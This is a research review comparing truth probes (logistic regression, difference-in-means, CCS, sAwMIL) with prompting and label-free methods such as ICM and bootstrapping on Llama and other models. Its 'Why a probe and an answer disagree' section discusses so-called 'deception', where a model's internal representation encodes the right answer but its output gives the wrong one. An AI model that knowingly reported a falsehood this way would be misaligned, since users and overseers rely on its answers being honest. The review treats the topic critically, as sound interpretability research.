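In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested whether a probe trained on one kind of factual statement works on others. They wrote several sets of templated statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words, and which of two numbers is larger. Other sets insert "not" or join two statements with "and" or "or". They also used three less tidy collections from earlier research.

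The models were Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and the probes were logistic regression, difference-in-means and CCS. Each contrast pair for CCS was a statement and its opposite, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y".

To decide which activations to read, the researchers had the model judge "The city of Chicago is in Canada", then replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding one from "The city of Toronto is in Canada". If this pushed the model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", the activation mattered to the answer. The influential activations were at the city's name, at the end of the statement (including the full stop), and at the answer itself. The researchers trained their probes on those at the end of the statement, using layer 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model.

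Probes for the two larger models transferred well. After training on number comparisons in both directions, all three kinds of probe exceeded 95% accuracy on Spanish translations. CCS and difference-in-means did about as well as logistic regression overall, so the lack of labels reduced accuracy only slightly on these simple statements.

Asking did worse in Marks and Tegmark's experiments, even with help from labels. Their prompting baseline was few-shot and calibrated, and they chose the number of examples and the prompts to maximise its accuracy. They still found it "surprisingly weak" and left it out of their main comparison.

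The probability a model gives to a statement's text does not reliably indicate whether the statement is true. In the largest model, this probability had a correlation of 0.85 with truth for plain statements about cities but −0.63 for negated ones, because "France" was still the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in". For this reason, probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets.

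The three kinds of probe had similar accuracy, but the directions they found differed in how much they changed the model's answers. Marks and Tegmark shifted the activations of false statements along each direction and measured how far the answers moved towards those for true statements, where 0 is no effect and 1 is the full distance. For probes trained on plain and negated city statements, the effect in the 13-billion-parameter model was 0.85 with difference-in-means, 0.33 with logistic regression and 0.31 with CCS.

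In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation for why a model trained to predict text would represent truth along a direction. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model can better predict what comes next if it can tell which kind of text it is processing. The researchers trained a one-layer model on artificial data with this property. It first memorised individual facts, and much later learned to separate true from false statements linearly, which improved its predictions.

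### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann reported in 2023 that an earlier kind of supervised probe, a small neural network, failed on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark add that CCS has similar problems, especially on models that generate text from left to right. The probes may therefore be detecting something that merely correlates with truth in their training data.

One candidate is close association. "Beijing" and "China" belong together, so in plain statements about cities a close association between the two names goes with truth. In negated statements it goes with falsehood. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let a be +1 for closely associated names and −1 for others. A probe that uses both features gives the score

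w₁t + w₂a

The score is (w₁ + w₂)t for plain statements, where a = t, and (w₁ − w₂)t for negated statements, where a = −t. If w₂ is larger than w₁, the probe gets every plain statement right and every negated one wrong. Labels for plain statements alone don't determine which feature the probe should use.

Training on both kinds of statement removes the ambiguity, because only truth then predicts the labels across all the training data. Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated city statements to the training data improved transfer, mostly to other negated statements. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also helped on datasets with a very different structure.

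*Probing the Geometry of Truth* argues that the failure on negation comes more from the models than from the probes. It tested four kinds of supervised probe, trained on plain statements about six topics, on negated versions of those statements. The probes failed on all six topics with both the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four topics with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with its instruction-tuned version. From Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards, the choice of probe made almost no difference.

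Any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success, which is a low bar. The results still support the claim that the same simple probe can fail on one model and work on another. However, a probe trained on both plain and negated statements might have found a consistent direction in the weaker models too.

The researchers also checked that the truth direction was not an artifact of training the probes. They trained probes on activations from a version of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, using statements about animals. The AUROCs on held-out statements were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model.

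### Why a probe and an answer disagree

When a probe is right and the model's answer is wrong, the model may know the truth and output something else. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined how often the evidence fits this explanation in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. It used three datasets: BoolQ; SciQ, a set of science exam questions, reduced here to one right and one wrong answer; and CREAK, a set of true and false statements written by crowdworkers. The supervised probes used logistic regression on the last layer.

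The table gives accuracy in percent. The last row combines the probabilities from the probe and the output, with a weight chosen on 500 labelled examples. A dash means the researchers gave no combined score.

| Method | BoolQ, GPT2-XL | BoolQ, GPT-J | SciQ, GPT2-XL | SciQ, GPT-J | CREAK, GPT2-XL | CREAK, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | 61.8 | 61.8 | 76.1 | 84.1 | 51.1 | 50.4 |
| Supervised probe | 62.9 | 62.5 | 78.8 | 88.6 | 63.5 | 71.0 |
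| Both combined | – | 62.7 | 79.7 | 90.5 | – | 71.3 |

The probe's lead is about one point on BoolQ and more than 20 on CREAK with GPT-J. To explain these leads, Liu and colleagues sorted the questions by the probability that each method gave to the right answer, with cut-offs at one third and two thirds:

| Probability from the probe | Output below 1/3 | Output between | Output above 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
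| Above 2/3 | "deception" | heterogeneity | agreement |
| Between | model confabulation | agreement | heterogeneity |
| Below 1/3 | agreement | probe confabulation | probe error |

"Deception" refers to cases where the probe is confidently right and the model's output is confidently wrong. For example, when asked "Is Sting a police officer?", the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.20, while the probe gave "yes" a 90% chance of being incorrect. The term is taken from earlier papers and does not imply that the model intends to mislead anyone.

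In model confabulation, the output is confidently wrong but the probe is unsure. The probe may still be more accurate because it leans slightly towards the right answer, but there is no sign of hidden knowledge that the output contradicts. Heterogeneity covers questions where one method is confidently right and the other is unsure. If the probe is the confident one on more of these questions, its overall accuracy will be higher, even though the output is better on some of them.

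Only CREAK had a significant number of "deception" cases, and it also had many cases of the reverse, probe error. On BoolQ and SciQ, confident contradictions were rare, and the output was right where the probe was wrong nearly as often as the other way round. In most disagreements on these two datasets, at least one method was uncertain. The probes were much better calibrated than GPT-J's output. Answers they gave with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time, while the output was reasonably well calibrated only on SciQ.

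The CREAK cases are weak evidence that the models encoded the right answer when they gave a wrong one. Both models scored about 50% on CREAK when prompted, no better than guessing, and the researchers used only one prompt template. They think better prompts would likely change the distribution of disagreements substantially, especially on CREAK. If a prompt makes a model give the same answer to nearly every question, the model will make many confident errors, and a probe that gets some of those questions right will seem to show that the model was deceptive.

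Part of the probe's advantage also comes from training on labels. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its answers were 6.9 points more accurate than the probe on SciQ and 4.0 points more accurate on CREAK, but 1.7 points less accurate on BoolQ. Fine-tuning is a more powerful use of labels than training a probe, though, because it changes every weight in the model.

Combining the two methods beat using the probe alone in four of the six cases, by 0.2 to 1.9 points. This suggests that the output reflected some information the probe did not capture.

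### A third answer: neither true nor false

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad ran the largest comparison on simple statements, testing 16 open models with about 3 to 15 billion parameters. Seven were default models, trained only to continue text, and nine were chat models. The statements were about where a city is, what a drug treats, or what a word means, and half contained "not".

Each statement was labelled true, false or "neither". The "neither" statements were about the invented places mentioned earlier, or about invented drugs and words. The researchers generated the invented names from letter patterns in real ones and removed any that turned out to exist, so a model cannot have learned whether statements about them are true.

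The third label conflicts with an assumption behind CCS, which pushes the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 1. A model with no information about a statement may give little support to both the statement and its negation. However, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad did not test CCS, and all their probes used labels.

For zero-shot prompting, the researchers gave the model a statement and six numbered options, then compared the probabilities it assigned to the numbers. One option stood for true, one for false and two for neither. The remaining two were meant to detect models that weren't following the instructions. The researchers did not calibrate the answers, and models tended to overuse one label. For example, the chat version of Qwen-2.5-14B chose "false" too often. Small changes in wording, or renumbering the options, sometimes changed the scores considerably.

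Three of the probes (difference-in-means, TTPD and supervised PCA) learned only from true and false statements. TTPD finds one direction for truth and another for whether the statement is negated. Supervised PCA reduces the activations to a few main directions before applying logistic regression.

To let these binary probes answer "neither", the researchers added a step called conformal prediction. It compares the score of a new statement with the scores of held-out labelled statements. For each possible label, it computes

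(1 + number of held-out statements that fit their own label no better) / (1 + number of held-out statements)

and drops the label if the result is 0.1 or less. If exactly one label remains, that is the answer, and otherwise the answer is "neither".

A fourth probe was a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap. Unlike the binary probes, it also learned from statements labelled "neither".

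The table gives the average Matthews correlation coefficient over the 16 models, calculated from each model's published scores. The coefficient is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for random ones. All the probes except sAwMIL (explained below) read the last token.

| Method | Cities | Drugs | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
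| Supervised PCA | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| SVM with three labels | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| sAwMIL with three labels | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

On average, all these probes beat asking, though they had an advantage because each was reported at the layer where it scored best. The exception is the chat version of Qwen-2.5-14B on cities, which scored 0.82 when asked, against 0.78 for TTPD, 0.73 for difference-in-means and 0.71 for supervised PCA.

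The binary probes' scores also depend on how they handle invented statements, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a probe confuses true and false ones. Given the composition of the datasets, a probe that classified every true and false statement correctly, but never answered "neither" and split the invented statements evenly between true and false, would score about 0.66 on cities, 0.77 on drugs and 0.51 on words. Difference-in-means averaged 0.68 on cities, so most of its errors there may concern places that do not exist. On the default version of Llama-3-8B, for example, it separated true from false city statements well but answered "neither" to only a minority of the invented ones.

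Qwen may have beaten the probes without being any better at telling true statements from false ones. Its prompt offered "neither" as an answer, while the binary probes were trained without any examples of it. To score 0.82 on cities, Qwen must have recognised some of the invented places.

### Reading every token

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested the probes on whole sentences by applying each probe to every token and using the label with the highest score anywhere in the sentence. The binary probes did much worse than prompting. On cities, difference-in-means fell from an average of 0.68 to 0.08, and prompting beat it on 14 of the 16 models.

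This is because a probe trained on last tokens can give confident scores to words such as "The city of", where nothing true or false has been stated yet, and one such score can decide the result. Someone who knows where a statement ends has no reason to use a last-token probe this way. In a long reply that mixes claims with other text, the right token is harder to find, and asking the model avoids having to find it.

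The researchers designed their own probe, sAwMIL, to find the informative tokens. It uses multiple-instance learning, in which a label applies to a group of items without specifying which item is responsible. For a probe that detects truth, the training has three steps:

1. Treat each statement as a group of token activations. In a true statement at least one token should have a positive score, and in the other statements none should. If one token in a true statement of n tokens scores +1 and the rest −1, the average is (2 − n)/n, or −0.8 for ten tokens. Train an SVM that requires an average at least this high for true statements, and a score of −1 or less for every token in the others, with a penalty for violations.
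2. Score all tokens in the true statements and label the highest-scoring ones as positive, but only if they belong to the part that settles the matter. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", this is "Latvia".
3. Train an ordinary SVM on the individual tokens with these new labels.

The researchers train similar probes for "false" and "neither", then combine the three into one set of probabilities. The second step uses extra supervision, because someone has to mark where the decisive part of each training statement begins.

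On whole sentences, sAwMIL was far better than the SVM trained on last tokens, which averaged only 0.49 on cities. On last tokens, this advantage mostly disappears. sAwMIL's headline scores, between 0.83 and 1.00, leave out statements on which it abstained. The table above shows its averages when it has to answer every statement, which are slightly below the SVM's. The large improvement over the binary probes therefore seems to come mainly from labelled examples of "neither", which both the SVM and sAwMIL were trained on.

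### Which models and facts favour asking

Chat training improved prompting much more than probing. On cities, prompting averaged 0.30 for the default models and 0.55 for the chat models, while difference-in-means averaged 0.66 and 0.70. The contrast is clearest for Mistral-7B, whose score rose from 0.00 to 0.44 with prompting but only from 0.68 to 0.72 with the probe. The default version's activations evidently contained a good deal of information about the cities that the multiple-choice prompt failed to bring out.

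This may be why asking did so badly in older experiments. GPT2-XL and GPT-J had no chat training, and a model trained only to continue text is less likely to treat a question as a request for the right answer.

The subject mattered as well. Even Qwen-2.5-14B's chat version lost its lead over the binary probes outside geography:

| Method, Qwen-2.5-14B chat | Cities | Drugs | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
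| Zero-shot prompting | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Supervised PCA | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| SVM with three labels | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

Half of the city names came from the world's most populous cities, whereas many of the dictionary statements are obscure or oddly phrased, such as "Towner is not a type of a resident". It is unclear what counts as a "type" in such a statement, but a probe trained on similar statements can learn how the dataset uses the word. Specialised training did not reliably improve the scores from asking. Two chat models fine-tuned on medical text scored 0.33 and 0.41 on the drug statements, compared with 0.37 for the ordinary chat version of Llama-3.1-8B.

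Asking is also more competitive when probes are trained on one subject and tested on another. Difference-in-means probes trained on drugs averaged 0.21 on the other two datasets, where zero-shot prompting averaged 0.28. Probes trained on cities scored about the same as prompting, at 0.22 and 0.21, and those trained on words beat it by 0.43 to 0.37. The SVM transferred much better, averaging between 0.61 and 0.77, but its training data included invented names labelled "neither", so it could apply that label to invented names in the new subject.

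## Better ways of asking: label-free prompting on Llama 3.1

Base models, which have had no chat training, often do badly when simply asked whether a statement is true. Wen and colleagues developed Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) to get better answers from these models without being given any labels. In ICM, a model labels a whole set of questions so that the labels fit together, then uses those labels as examples or training data. On two of three tasks, ICM came within about a point of training on true labels, and it beat CCS on all three. However, *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) got most of the same improvement from much simpler prompts.

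### How ICM chooses labels

ICM is based on the idea that correct labels make one another easier to predict. If a prompt contains twenty maths solutions with correct labels, the model can infer that "True" means "correctly solved" and label the next solution accordingly. Labels that follow no pattern don't help the model predict the next one.

To measure this, ICM takes each labelled example in turn, puts all the others in the prompt, and records the log-probability the model gives to the label. The sum is the mutual predictability of the set:

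P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples)

Here D is the labelled set, xᵢ is a question with a proposed answer, and yᵢ is its label. For three labels with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, P(D) is −0.43.

Labels would also be easy to predict if every one of them were "True". ICM therefore checks for contradictions. Two solutions to a maths problem with different final answers can't both be right, and neither can "Response A is better than Response B" and the reverse. If I(D) is the number of contradictions, the full score is

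U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

Wen and colleagues start with α = 50 and lower it to 20 or 30 if the search is too slow. With α = 50, the penalty for contradictions is small. A contradictory pair adds 2 to I(D), because the sum counts it in both orders. This lowers U(D) no more than a drop in one label's probability from 0.90 to 0.86 would. The researchers found that maximising U(D) alone left many contradictions, so ICM also repairs them directly.

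With 2,560 examples there are 2²⁵⁶⁰ possible sets of labels, far too many to compare. ICM searches among them with a method based on simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse solution in order to avoid getting stuck:

1. Pick eight examples and label them at random.
2. Pick another example, which may already have a label. Unlabelled examples that could contradict existing labels have a much higher chance of selection.
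3. Put the other labelled examples in the prompt and give the new example the label the model finds more probable.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of labelling the two examples and keep the one with the highest U(D).
5. If U(D) has risen, keep the change. If it has changed by a negative amount Δ, keep it with probability exp(Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls as the search continues. Then return to step 2.

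The temperature starts at 10 and falls to about 1.3 after 1,000 steps. Suppose the model gives a new label a probability of 0.9, and adding it doesn't affect the other labels. With α = 50, U(D) falls by 5.3. ICM would keep this label 59% of the time at the start but less than 2% of the time after 1,000 steps. At that point, it would still keep a label with a probability of 0.99 67% of the time. Late in the search, ICM mostly accepts labels that the model gives a very high probability or that make other labels more predictable.

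The search starts from eight randomly labelled examples. When Wen and colleagues made all eight labels wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately, because the search can return to an example and correct its label. When they instead labelled every example at the start, either randomly or with zero-shot answers, the search often got stuck with poor labels.

### The comparison with CCS

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three tasks: judging answers to TruthfulQA questions, judging language models' solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K), and judging which of two chatbot replies is more helpful and harmless (Alpaca). They used the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 for GSM8K and the 70-billion-parameter base version for the other two, and labelled 2,000 to 2,600 training examples per task.

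The table gives accuracy in percent. Alpaca's training data has only one human judgement per pair, so it has no "true" labels of the same quality as the test set's, which come from a majority vote of four people. Training on the single judgements did substantially worse than ICM.

| Task | Zero-shot | CCS | ICM | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| GSM8K | 48 | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
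| Alpaca | 50 | 53.0 | 68.0 | – |

CCS closes 63% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and true labels on GSM8K but only 9% on TruthfulQA. ICM closes at least 96% on both. The CCS scores are also generous, because the researchers used the layer and sign with the highest accuracy, and accuracy varied a lot between layers. On Alpaca's 933 test examples, random guessing has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so the best of many layers could reach 53% by luck.

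For the reference in the last column, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model on true labels rather than training a supervised probe. This reference is a good comparison for ICM because the two differ only in where the labels came from. The comparison between ICM and CCS is harder to interpret because CCS leaves the model unchanged. ICM may have scored higher because it found better labels, or because fine-tuning makes better use of any labels than a linear probe can.

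A supervised probe on the same activations would help separate these explanations. If it reached only 70% on GSM8K, for example, the 67% from CCS would be close to the best a linear probe could do, and most of ICM's lead would come from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the model on CCS's labels would also help. Liu and colleagues found with GPT2-XL that fine-tuning can beat a linear probe by several points even when both methods have labels.

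ICM also did much better than zero-shot prompting of Llama's chat versions. Chat training usually makes prompting more effective, but it evidently didn't bring out everything these models could do on the three tasks. Wen and colleagues write in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog post summarising the work, that as far as they know, Meta had not trained the chat model directly on these tasks.

### Random labels and the model's own answers

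Shrivastava and colleagues tested which components of ICM are useful. They used the same datasets and models, and started with few-shot prompts whose examples were randomly labeled, half "True" and half "False".

A prompt with random labels contains no information about which answers are right, but it still helps. Four such examples raised accuracy over zero-shot prompting by about 10 points on GSM8K and about 13 points on TruthfulQA. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within a point of few-shot prompting with true labels. Overall, prompts with random labels closed between 53% and 93% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompts with many correctly labelled examples.

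The researchers suggest that the examples make the task and the expected answer words clearer to the model. The balanced labels may also counteract a model's bias towards one answer. But on the task of identifying which blog post a man wrote, accuracy was significantly lower with random examples than with zero-shot prompting.

On GSM8K, random labels reached at most about 61%, while prompts with correct labels reached about 68% with 16 examples. To close the rest of the gap, Shrivastava and colleagues used bootstrapping, which puts the model's own answers in the prompt:

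1. Ask the model about some training questions zero-shot.
2. Use eight of these answers, half "True" and half "False", as examples for labelling a second batch of questions.
3. Use 128 answers from the second batch as examples for the test questions.

Results improved after one round on TruthfulQA, but only after two on GSM8K. Further rounds or more examples added at most a point or two. Choosing only the model's most confident answers helped on TruthfulQA after one round, but made little difference after two.

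The other useful component was logical consistency. Suppose a claim's score is the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False", and the model scores "A is better than B" at 3.0 and "B is better than A" at 2.5. With zero-shot prompting, both claims are labelled "True", so one label is wrong. Enforcing consistency keeps "True" only for the claim with the higher score. Without this constraint, a model that always gave "True" a higher probability than "False" would score 50% on Alpaca, even if it gave the better reply the higher score every time.

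This appears to be a large part of the problem with asking zero-shot. Shrivastava and colleagues found that fine-tuning the models on their own zero-shot answers, corrected only for consistency, almost matched fine-tuning on true labels for Alpaca and GSM8K, but not for TruthfulQA. The correction works like calibration with a separate cut-off for each question.

Bootstrapping with consistency closed 83–100% of the gap to prompts with true labels. When used for fine-tuning, it closed 91–99% of the gap between an untrained model and one trained on true labels. The researchers enforced consistency only on the training questions, because someone checking an answer may not have a competing one to compare it with. This restriction seems stricter than necessary for comparisons like Alpaca, where the user already has two replies and can ask about them in both orders.

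### Is mutual predictability important?

Bootstrapping does about as well as ICM without calculating P(D), so the search for mutually predictable labels may be unnecessary on these tasks. Fabien Roger, who worked on both projects, was at first impressed by the combination of consistency and mutual predictability. Roger later edited a comment on Wen and colleagues' results to express more scepticism that mutual predictability was essential.

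Wen and colleagues have some evidence for it. They flipped some of the true labels at random until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's labels, then used each set in few-shot prompts. The ICM labels worked substantially better. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) found the same with Llama 3.1 70B on survey questions about people's opinions, where equally accurate but less coherent labels did worse than ICM's. The ICM labels gave 71.7% accuracy on one survey dataset and 81.9% on another, compared with 71.2% and 81.0% for true labels.

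These experiments show that label errors hurt a model's performance less when they fit a pattern than when they are random, but they don't show that ICM's search is needed to get labels with patterned errors. Bootstrapping also chooses each label based on earlier ones, so it tends to raise mutual predictability without measuring it. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to group the two methods. It treats both as searches for answers that are jointly probable under the pretrained model, and argues that this works when the model already approximates the data-generating process well.

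ICM can't recover a concept that isn't already salient to the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the task description pointed to that preference. In the discussion of the paper, another commenter described running ICM on a set of everyday moral dilemmas. According to the model's own explanations, the labels separated restraint and self-care from assertive or dutiful choices. Like CCS, ICM finds some salient contrast, and whether it is the intended one depends on the model and the data.

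### Leaked answers, failed replications and cost

ICM's most impressive result, 90.9% on TruthfulQA, is its least reliable. Wen and colleagues describe the consistency rule for this dataset as "two different answers cannot both be true", but Shrivastava and colleagues found that the rule ICM actually used depends on the true labels. It requires two answers to the same question to have the same label if both are true or both are false, and different labels otherwise.

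For a question with six proposed answers, there are 64 ways to assign "True" and "False". The rule leaves only two, one entirely correct and one entirely wrong, so a model that is sure about one answer gets the other five right as well. Shrivastava and colleagues give the example of a question asking for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government. The answers are London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, all of which count as false. The rule allows either four true answers or four false ones, and four different cities can't all be the biggest, so all four answers must be false.

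The rule applies to the training questions, so the model doesn't get this help on the test questions. But it learned from labels partly derived from the true ones, so it is less surprising that it did almost as well as a model trained on true labels. For the same reason, the 28-point lead over CCS on TruthfulQA is not a fair measure of the two methods. Shrivastava and colleagues kept the rule to make the scores comparable, so their TruthfulQA results with consistency have the same weakness. The rules for GSM8K and Alpaca use only the text of the answers, so ICM's 10-point and 15-point leads over CCS there don't depend on a leak.

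Wen and colleagues worried that they might have used labels by accident, so they reran the experiments on files with the labels removed. One of them also replicated the findings with separate code on a base version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. However, removing the labels would not expose the problem on TruthfulQA if the file still recorded which answers had to match.

Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results with its published code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog-post task, accuracy rose to about 65% and then drifted down to about 60%. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings matched theirs, and other researchers reported similar trouble. Stopping the search when accuracy peaked would have given good labels, but finding that point requires knowing the right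 answers.

ICM also requires a lot of computation. It needs only two to four steps per labelled example, but each step recalculates the probability of every label in the set, so the number of model runs grows with the square of the number of examples. Labelling 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four high-end Nvidia processors. Bootstrapping labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes with up to 128 examples in the prompt, and in a few minutes with up to 32.

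### More true labels

All the results so far come from training sets of about 2,000 examples. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many, and Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with about 30,000. Training on true labels then improved accuracy by about 10 points. The label-free methods mostly didn't improve, and some collapsed to 50–55% accuracy after one or two passes over the data.

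The collapse happened when the model kept producing new labels during training. Generating all the labels once, before training, prevented this, but the larger dataset still did not improve results with bootstrapping or random few-shot labels. The researchers did not test ICM at this size.

They suggest that a small amount of fine-tuning mainly brings out what a model can already do, while a larger amount teaches it something new. Only correct labels can teach it something new. For Alpaca, this could include how human judges weigh helpfulness against other qualities. Similar conventions may also have raised the supervised scores in the first benchmark.

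Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained reward models, which score chatbot replies. With Claude 4 Sonnet, a reward model trained on ICM labels for 5,000 pairs of replies beat one trained on 512 human labels by 6% on average, but lost to one trained on 5,000 human labels. On two difficult test sets where most of the reward models scored close to chance, the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 0.66 accuracy. The finding that ICM matches true labels therefore applies to a particular amount of training data, and the match can disappear when more labels are available.

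### Why CCS did badly in one study and well in the other

Label-free probes did far better in a small experiment that began with Roger's comment on ICM. Roger applied ICM's idea to activations by searching for consistent labels that a linear probe could predict well. Roger trained the probe on some of the questions, used it to predict the labels of the rest, and looked for the set of labels with the smallest prediction error. The experiment used layer 33 of Llama 2 13B, with 100 unlabelled questions for training and 100 for testing.

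On most of the datasets, this probe recovered almost all of the improvement that labels would have given. AG News was an exception, perhaps because of its unusual prompt format. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the probe and CCS did about equally well, and both were often very close to the supervised ceiling. Bugs affected some of the other methods they tested, so the comparison doesn't show how the PCA probe would have done. The researchers attribute the similarity between the probe and CCS to both methods favouring directions along which the two groups of answers are far apart. In CCS, the confidence term of the loss has this effect.

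CCS scored 29 points below the true-label baseline on TruthfulQA in one study and nearly matched the true-label baseline on several datasets in the other, partly because the baselines were different. Wen and colleagues compared CCS with a fine-tuned model, while Shrivastava and colleagues compared it with a supervised probe. A label-free probe can come close to a supervised probe and still score far below a fine-tuned model.

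The tasks also differed. Roger used datasets from earlier work on truth probes, where truth is often one of the most salient differences between the halves of a contrast pair. Judging a multi-step maths solution or choosing the better of two long replies is harder, and the model may not represent the result as clearly at the last token. Shrivastava and colleagues regard the strong probe scores as another sign that these datasets are too easy to be a good test.

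The different metrics may also have contributed. Roger reported AUROC, while Wen and colleagues reported accuracy, which a badly placed cut-off can lower. Both used whichever of the two signs scored better. Roger's scores are less precise because they come from only 100 test questions. Without random probes for comparison, it is hard to know how much of the success came from training.

Better prompts might have helped CCS as well. On Llama 3.1 8B, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* found that adding worked examples to the prompt generally made supervised truth probes more accurate. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, imperfect examples helped about as much as entirely correct ones. If the same is true of label-free probes, comparing ICM with a CCS probe given single questions without examples would exaggerate the difference between searching for labels and searching for a direction.

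The different ceilings and the easier datasets seem the most important of these explanations. But nobody can tell how much of the difference each one explains without a supervised probe trained on the activations that Wen and colleagues used.

### What "zero-shot" leaves open

Wen and colleagues used a zero-shot baseline prompt that Anthropic had optimised to make base models behave like assistants. But the prompt ended with a space, a flaw that is easy to miss.

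A Llama model usually treats a word and the space before it as a single token. After "The capital of France is", the natural next token is " Paris", including the space. If the prompt already ends in a space, that token no longer fits. In ordinary text, a separate space token mostly comes before numbers, so the model tends to continue with a number. Shrivastava and colleagues give the example "1300KM from Spain".

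*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) calls this the prompt boundary problem. No token can cross the point where the prompt ends, so the model may have to continue from a token sequence it rarely saw in training. When *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) added spaces, tabs or line breaks to the end of programming problems, the share that a 7-billion-parameter model solved varied between 0% and 34%.

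The effect was smaller on the truthfulness tasks. Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy slightly and few-shot accuracy with random labels by more. The published ICM scores come from prompts with the space, so they may be somewhat too low. Shrivastava and colleagues compare these scores with those of their own simpler methods, which slightly favours the simpler methods.

The blog-post task shows how much such details can matter. Wen and colleagues reported about 65% for zero-shot prompting and 80% for prompts with true labels. Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% and 78% for the same two methods and could not fully explain why their results differed from the earlier ones. A method that improves on zero-shot prompting by 3 points would close a fifth of the gap between the two methods in the first study and all of it in the second.

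The choice of prompt also changes how useful a probe appears. On GSM8K, CCS beat its original zero-shot baseline by 19 points. Few-shot prompting with random labels, which needs no more label information than zero-shot prompting, reached about 61%, reducing CCS's lead to about 6 points. Bootstrapping reduces it further. On TruthfulQA, if random labels add 13 points to a zero-shot accuracy of about 60%, prompting beats CCS by 10 points. Canavan and colleagues therefore tested random-label and bootstrapped few-shot prompts alongside the probes when they moved to harder data, where both prompting and probes did considerably worse.

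## Harder conditions: competing features, unbalanced data and questions without answers

Most experiments so far used data that suit label-free methods. About half the correct answers were "Yes", every question had a right answer, and truth was usually one of the most salient features. Shrivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their results come from such idealised conditions. In early 2026, Canavan and colleagues built datasets that each lack one of these properties, and compared prompting, label-free probes and supervised probes on the same Llama 3.1 models. No method without labels for the task did well on all the datasets.

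### One set of activations for every probe

The comparison between CCS and ICM was hard to interpret because CCS used a linear probe and ICM fine-tuned the whole model. Canavan and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same layer and the same scoring rule for all their probes. Each probe scores a claim by how much further its "True" half lies along the probe's direction than its "False" half. Any difference between CCS and the supervised probe must therefore come from how they were trained. The prompting methods score a claim by the log-probability of the positive answer minus that of the negative one.

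| Method | Fitted to | Labels used in fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | nothing | none |
| Few-shot, random labels | examples from the task | none |
| Few-shot, bootstrapped | examples from the task | the model's own answers |
| Few-shot, correct labels | examples from the task | correct labels for the task |
| Random probe | nothing | none |
| CCS and PCA probe | contrast pairs from the task | none |
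| Easy-to-hard probe | number comparisons | correct labels for the comparisons |
| Supervised probe | contrast pairs from the task | correct labels for the task |

The easy-to-hard probe imitates a situation in which people can check simple claims but not the ones they care about. The researchers trained it on statements from Marks and Tegmark's collection about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it unchanged to maths solutions, political statements and computer commands. Adding more of that collection to the training data made little difference in a preliminary test on maths.

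The label-free results still depend on a few labels, which the researchers used to choose each probe's sign and the layer where CCS did best. This choice of layer favours CCS over the other probes. The supervised probe might have scored higher at another layer, so a small gap between it and CCS would be weak evidence that labels add little.

The models were base versions of Llama 3.1 and had to answer without writing out any reasoning, which makes it hard to judge a maths solution. In earlier experiments by Shrivastava and colleagues, few-shot prompts with correct labels reached only about 68% on GSM8K with the 8-billion-parameter model. A 10-point drop from there would remove more than half of the lead over guessing.

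### A professor's opinion

To test competing features, Canavan and colleagues showed the 8-billion-parameter model a GSM8K problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, followed by the claim that the first solution was more correct than the second. They then picked one of the two solutions at random and made it stand out in one of three ways:

- The prompt says "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by that solution's answer.
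- The solution has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops.
- The solution is in the past or future tense.

The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with the altered punctuation and within 2 points with the altered tense. The researchers suggest that agreement with the professor is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

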